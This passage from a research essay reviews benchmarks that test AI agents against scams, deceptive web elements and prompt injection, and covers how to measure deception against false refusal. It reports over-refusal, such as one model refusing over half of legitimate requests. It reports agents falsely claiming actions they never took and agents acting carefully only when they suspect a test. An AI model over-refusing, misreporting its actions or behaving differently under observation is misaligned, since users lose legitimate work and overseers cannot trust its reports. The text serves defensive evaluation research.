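With safety instructions, GPT-5.4 was almost immune to the attacks, but it refused more than half of the legitimate requests. An agent that refused everything would resist slightly more attacks but be useless. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that He and colleagues trained against an AI attacker, still fell for many attacks but seldom refused a legitimate request. It completed 77.5% of the legitimate tasks after verifying the request, up from at most 12.5% before training. The published percentages for legitimate tasks are all multiples of 2.5, so there may have been only 40 such tasks.

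An agent can also avoid traps because it can't use the website. *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on pages with deceptive buttons and advertisements. The model Qwen3-VL-4B clicked on a deceptive element in only 2% of tasks, but it completed only 6.5% of all tasks. In Wu and colleagues' AgentBait experiments, refusals accounted for 72.4% of the failed attacks, and the rest failed for reasons such as timeouts.

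Several AgentBait researchers later built WebTrap Farm to deal with this problem. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) pair each attack with a harmless counterpart that requires the same clicks and typing. If the agent avoids the attack but completes the counterpart, the benchmark counts a successful defence. If it completes neither, the benchmark leaves the attack out of the deception rate.

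### Seven elements of a test

Published benchmarks contain parts of a good test. The last column of the table below covers tests of bait on language-model agents. "No" means no published test appears to have tried the element.

| Element | Explanation it helps to rule out | Already tried? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched legitimate and trap versions of a task | The agent refuses everything or can't do the task | Yes |
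| Attractiveness varied separately from danger | The agent is reacting to something else | No |
| Whole families of trap kept out of training | The agent has memorised certain scams | No |
| Traps that pay out first | The agent is safe only until an offer has paid | No |
| An attacker who adapts to the trained agent | The traps were too weak | Partly |
| Scoring by actions | The agent voices concern and pays anyway | Yes |
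| Checks for test awareness | The agent is careful only when it suspects a test | Partly |

Even tests that pair an attack with a harmless version could match the two more closely. WebTrap Farm's harmless version of a malicious download removes the lure and tells the agent to download the file. This shows that the agent can click the button, but not whether it would refuse a legitimate download found during another task. SEA's legitimate requests are better for measuring false refusals, but the agent can always confirm them with the user's family or records, whereas in half of the attacks those channels are blocked or an accomplice answers. A stricter pair would be two copies of one shop that differ only in a clause of the terms, such as a hidden monthly charge.

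A third version of the test, in which an honest offer turns out badly, would show whether a shopping agent mistakes bad luck for fraud. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tests hacking agents against decoy applications, real applications with a flaw, and real applications without one, which are the equivalent of the honest offer. The agent gets the same kind of instructions each time, and the researchers record how often it mistakes a real application for a decoy, because an agent that expects decoys may dismiss a real target.

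A test of how attractiveness affects an agent needs both honest and dishonest offers, each on ordinary and generous terms. WebTrap Farm comes closest, because some of its traps contain no lure or injected instruction. These traps worked about as well as the others. SeeAct, one of the agent programs tested, took the harmful action 50% of the time without injected instructions and 49% with them. The text version of Browser Use, another program, did so 41% of the time without deceptive wording and 36% with it. The wording may sometimes have alerted the model. Without this comparison, a researcher could easily have blamed the lure for failures it didn't cause. But WebTrap Farm has no honest offers that vary in the same way.

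A fuller test could also vary whether attractive offers are more likely to be traps. In one set of tasks, honest offers and traps would have the same spread of prices, so a low price would not help the agent tell them apart. In another set, most of the very low prices would belong to traps. An agent that had learned to use attractiveness as evidence would become more cautious only in the second set, while one that had only learned to avoid bargains would refuse them in both.

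**New families of trap.** He and colleagues kept their 320 test tasks out of training, but the training tasks covered some of the same areas of life, and GPT-5.4 played the attacker in both training and testing. Zhang and colleagues also tested on separate examples, but they didn't hold out a whole category of deception.

An agent that is cautious about one family of scams may not be cautious about another. In ScamWorld, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell for 6% of prize scams and 58% of investment scams. Wu and colleagues sorted ScamWorld's frauds into 14 families, so a researcher could test whether trained suspicion carries over to an unfamiliar family by training an agent on 13 of them and testing it on the one left out, then repeating this for each family.

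SEA's attackers often start with a small request, such as a 50-yuan registration fee, and work up to thousands. He et al. found that agents judged each request separately and lost track of the total risk. But those agents were paying from the start. A test modelled on the JaredFromSubway theft would first let the agent earn real profits, and would include an honest partner that also paid every time. It should record the most the agent could lose at each stage, because an acceptance rate would count the first small trade and the last large one equally.

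SEA's attacker changes tactics during a conversation, for example by moving from urgency to emotional pressure after a refusal. It also learned from its failures while the defender was training. But in the final test it followed attack plans people had written in advance, so nobody redesigned the traps to target the trained agent.

Attack plans written by people succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, while the best set written by a language model succeeded 31.3% of the time. In the models' plans, the attacker often asked for implausible sums straight away. Testing with a weak automated attacker can therefore make an untrained agent look fairly safe.

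ScamWorld and WebTrap Farm both score what happens on the web page, not what the agent says about it. SEA also counts false reports of action, such as an agent saying it has called the police when it has contacted no one. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims in 160 conversations. Adding safety instructions to GLM-5 cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 61.8% to 36.9%, but raised the number of these claims from 187 to 221. A test that relied on the agent's own account would have overstated the improvement.

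Wu and colleagues checked whether test awareness affected their ScamWorld results by leaving out episodes in which an agent mentioned being tested. The results changed little. But an agent can suspect a test without writing it down. A stronger check would randomly assign the same task to a more or less realistic setting and compare what agents do. Even then, similar results would not prove that the agents believed either setting was real.

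The test should also use the same surrounding program before and after training. In WebTrap Farm, the programs Agent-E and Skyvern 2.0 both used GPT-4o as the model, but Agent-E resisted 84% of the attacks that counted and Skyvern 2.0 resisted 43%. Changing the program could therefore easily hide or exaggerate the effect of training.

### What to measure

Tests should report the deception rate beside the false refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent declines because it takes them for traps. An agent may also fail a legitimate task because it got lost, and that failure is not a false refusal. Tests should count the times the agent stops to ask the user separately, because a question usually inconveniences the user less than an abandoned task.

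Calibration measures whether the agent's stated probabilities are right. If it gives 100 offers a 20% chance of being a trap, about 20 of them should be traps. This isn't enough by itself. An agent that gave every ScamWorld site an 87% chance of being a scam would be perfectly calibrated, because 87% of them are, but it couldn't tell one site from another. The Brier score takes both problems into account. If $q_i$ is the stated chance that offer $i$ is a trap, and $y_i$ is 1 for a trap and 0 for an honest offer, the score over $n$ offers is

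$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and an agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.

No published test of bait appears to have collected such probabilities and checked them. Robinson and colleagues came close by asking agents to rate advised actions from −1 to 1. Starting from even odds, their program converts a rating of $v$ into a probability of $(1+v)/2$ that the adviser is helpful. The average ratings correspond to a 77% chance for good advice and 26% for bad. The researchers didn't report whether advisers given a 77% chance of being helpful were helpful 77% of the time.

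Zhang and colleagues trained a model to judge each click and state its confidence, but their reward doesn't encourage accurate probabilities. Ignoring an adjustment for where on the page the click falls, a correct judgement with confidence $\gamma$ earns $\gamma$ and a wrong one loses $k\gamma$, where $k$ depends on the mistake. If the model has a chance $r$ of being right, its expected reward is

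$$\gamma\,[r-(1-r)k].$$

The model does best by stating a confidence as close as possible to 1 if the bracket is positive, or to 0 if it is negative. It never gains by stating 70% when it is 70% sure.

A test should first record what the agent does unprompted, then ask for its estimated probability of fraud in a separate copy of the episode, because the question can make the agent suspicious. Researchers could then check the agent's action against the acceptance rule described earlier. An agent that states a 60% chance of fraud and still pays may be failing to act on its suspicion, while one that states 1% may be failing to recognize the fraud.

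The fourth measure, expected loss, combines the two kinds of error. Let $s$ be the share of sites that are scams, $D$ the deception rate, $F$ the false refusal rate, $L$ the average loss to a successful scam and $V$ the value of a completed task. The expected loss per site is

$$sDL+(1-s)FV.$$

The size of each loss can matter more than the number of deceptions. When SEA's attackers added prompt injection to their messages, their success rate against Kimi-2.5 rose from 36% to 66% of tasks, but its average loss per task fell from 864 yuan to 577. He and colleagues think injection cut short the gradual escalation, so agents often paid a small sum and then stopped.

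### When ScamWorld's warning is worth using

The one-sentence warning in ScamWorld cut deception by 24 percentage points and completion of legitimate tasks by 3. Its benefit per site is $0.24sL$, and its cost is $0.03(1-s)V$. The warning is therefore worth using if

$$s>\frac{0.03V}{0.03V+0.24L}.$$

If the loss from a scam equals the value of a completed task, the threshold is 3/27, or about 11% of sites. If the loss is ten times that value, the threshold is 3/243, or about 1.2%.

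The 3-point figure is uncertain because it comes from five failures in 159 attempts at only 53 legitimate sites. If those attempts were independent, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points, but they weren't fully independent because the same three models visited every site.

| Drop in legitimate completion | Break-even share if a scam costs one task's value | Ten times as much | A hundred times as much |
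|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 3 points | 11% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 7 points | 23% | 2.8% | 0.29% |

The threshold also varies between models. Qwen accounted for four of the five failures on legitimate tasks and had fewer deceptions to prevent, so its threshold would be about 30% if a failed task and a successful deception are equally bad. Kimi lost no legitimate tasks, so on these figures the warning is always worthwhile for it. Measuring a 3% failure rate to within about one percentage point would take about 1,100 legitimate sites.

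The same calculation can compare two agents. GPT-5.4 with safety instructions fell for SEA's attacks 38 percentage points less often than the trained Qwen3-8B, but refused legitimate requests 50 points more often. If both errors are equally bad, GPT-5.4 is the better choice only if attacks make up more than about 57% of requests. If a successful attack is ten times as bad as refusing a legitimate request, the threshold is about 12%.

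### How often real users meet scams

The best available figures on scam exposure are for people. In *Ctrl+Alt+Deceive*, Kotzias, Pachilakis and colleagues (2025) studied browsing data from customers of a large security company. Over about ten months of 2023, desktop users made 196.9 billion page visits, of which about 69.1 million, or one in 2,850, were to known scam sites. On a typical day, 0.8% of desktop devices and 0.3% of mobile devices encountered at least one scam site.

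At a scam rate of 0.035%, ScamWorld's warning would be worthwhile only if a scam cost about 356 times as much as a completed task was worth. At 0.8%, a scam would need to cost about 16 times as much. Suppose a completed purchase saves the user $5 worth of time and a scam costs $200, or 40 times as much. The warning is then worthwhile only when the scam rate is above 0.31%, so it would be justified at 0.8% but not at 0.035%.

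Neither rate fits a shopping agent well. Most page visits are probably to familiar sites, so the first rate is likely too low for an agent sent to find a bargain at an unfamiliar shop. The second counts devices per day, but an agent may do many tasks in a day or none. Both exclude scam sites that weren't on the researchers' lists. Agents may also choose sites differently from people, who reached at least 13% of the scam pages through advertisements. No published study appears to have measured how often AI agents meet scams in ordinary use.

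Traps make up a far larger share of test sets than any of these figures. Scams make up 87% of ScamWorld's sites, and 35% of the pages in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark are deceptive. Suppose an agent learns to give accurate probabilities for ScamWorld's mixture and assigns a certain page a 90% chance of being a scam. If only one site in 1,000 were a scam, the same evidence would justify a probability of 0.13%. An agent that kept its old estimate would refuse many honest offers.

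Training can also build in assumptions about which errors are worse. Zhang and colleagues set the basic penalty for approving a deceptive click at ten times the penalty for blocking a legitimate one. A small model used as the judge cut another agent's deceptive clicks from 23.5% of tasks to none, but completed tasks fell from 43.5% to 35.5%. With a larger judge, deceptive clicks fell to 1.5% and completion rose to 58%. The penalty therefore doesn't have to make an agent less useful, but a judge that is poor at telling the two kinds of click apart may block too many legitimate ones.

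Researchers can measure the deception and false refusal rates separately on a trap-heavy test set, then combine them using the share of scams expected in actual use. The test set therefore doesn't need a realistic share of scams, which at the page-visit rate would mean about 2,850 honest pages for each scam. Developers also need to account for the expected share of scams when they decide how suspicious an agent has to be before it refuses. A setting that suits an agent hunting for bargains at unknown shops could be far too cautious for one that reorders groceries from the same supermarket every week.
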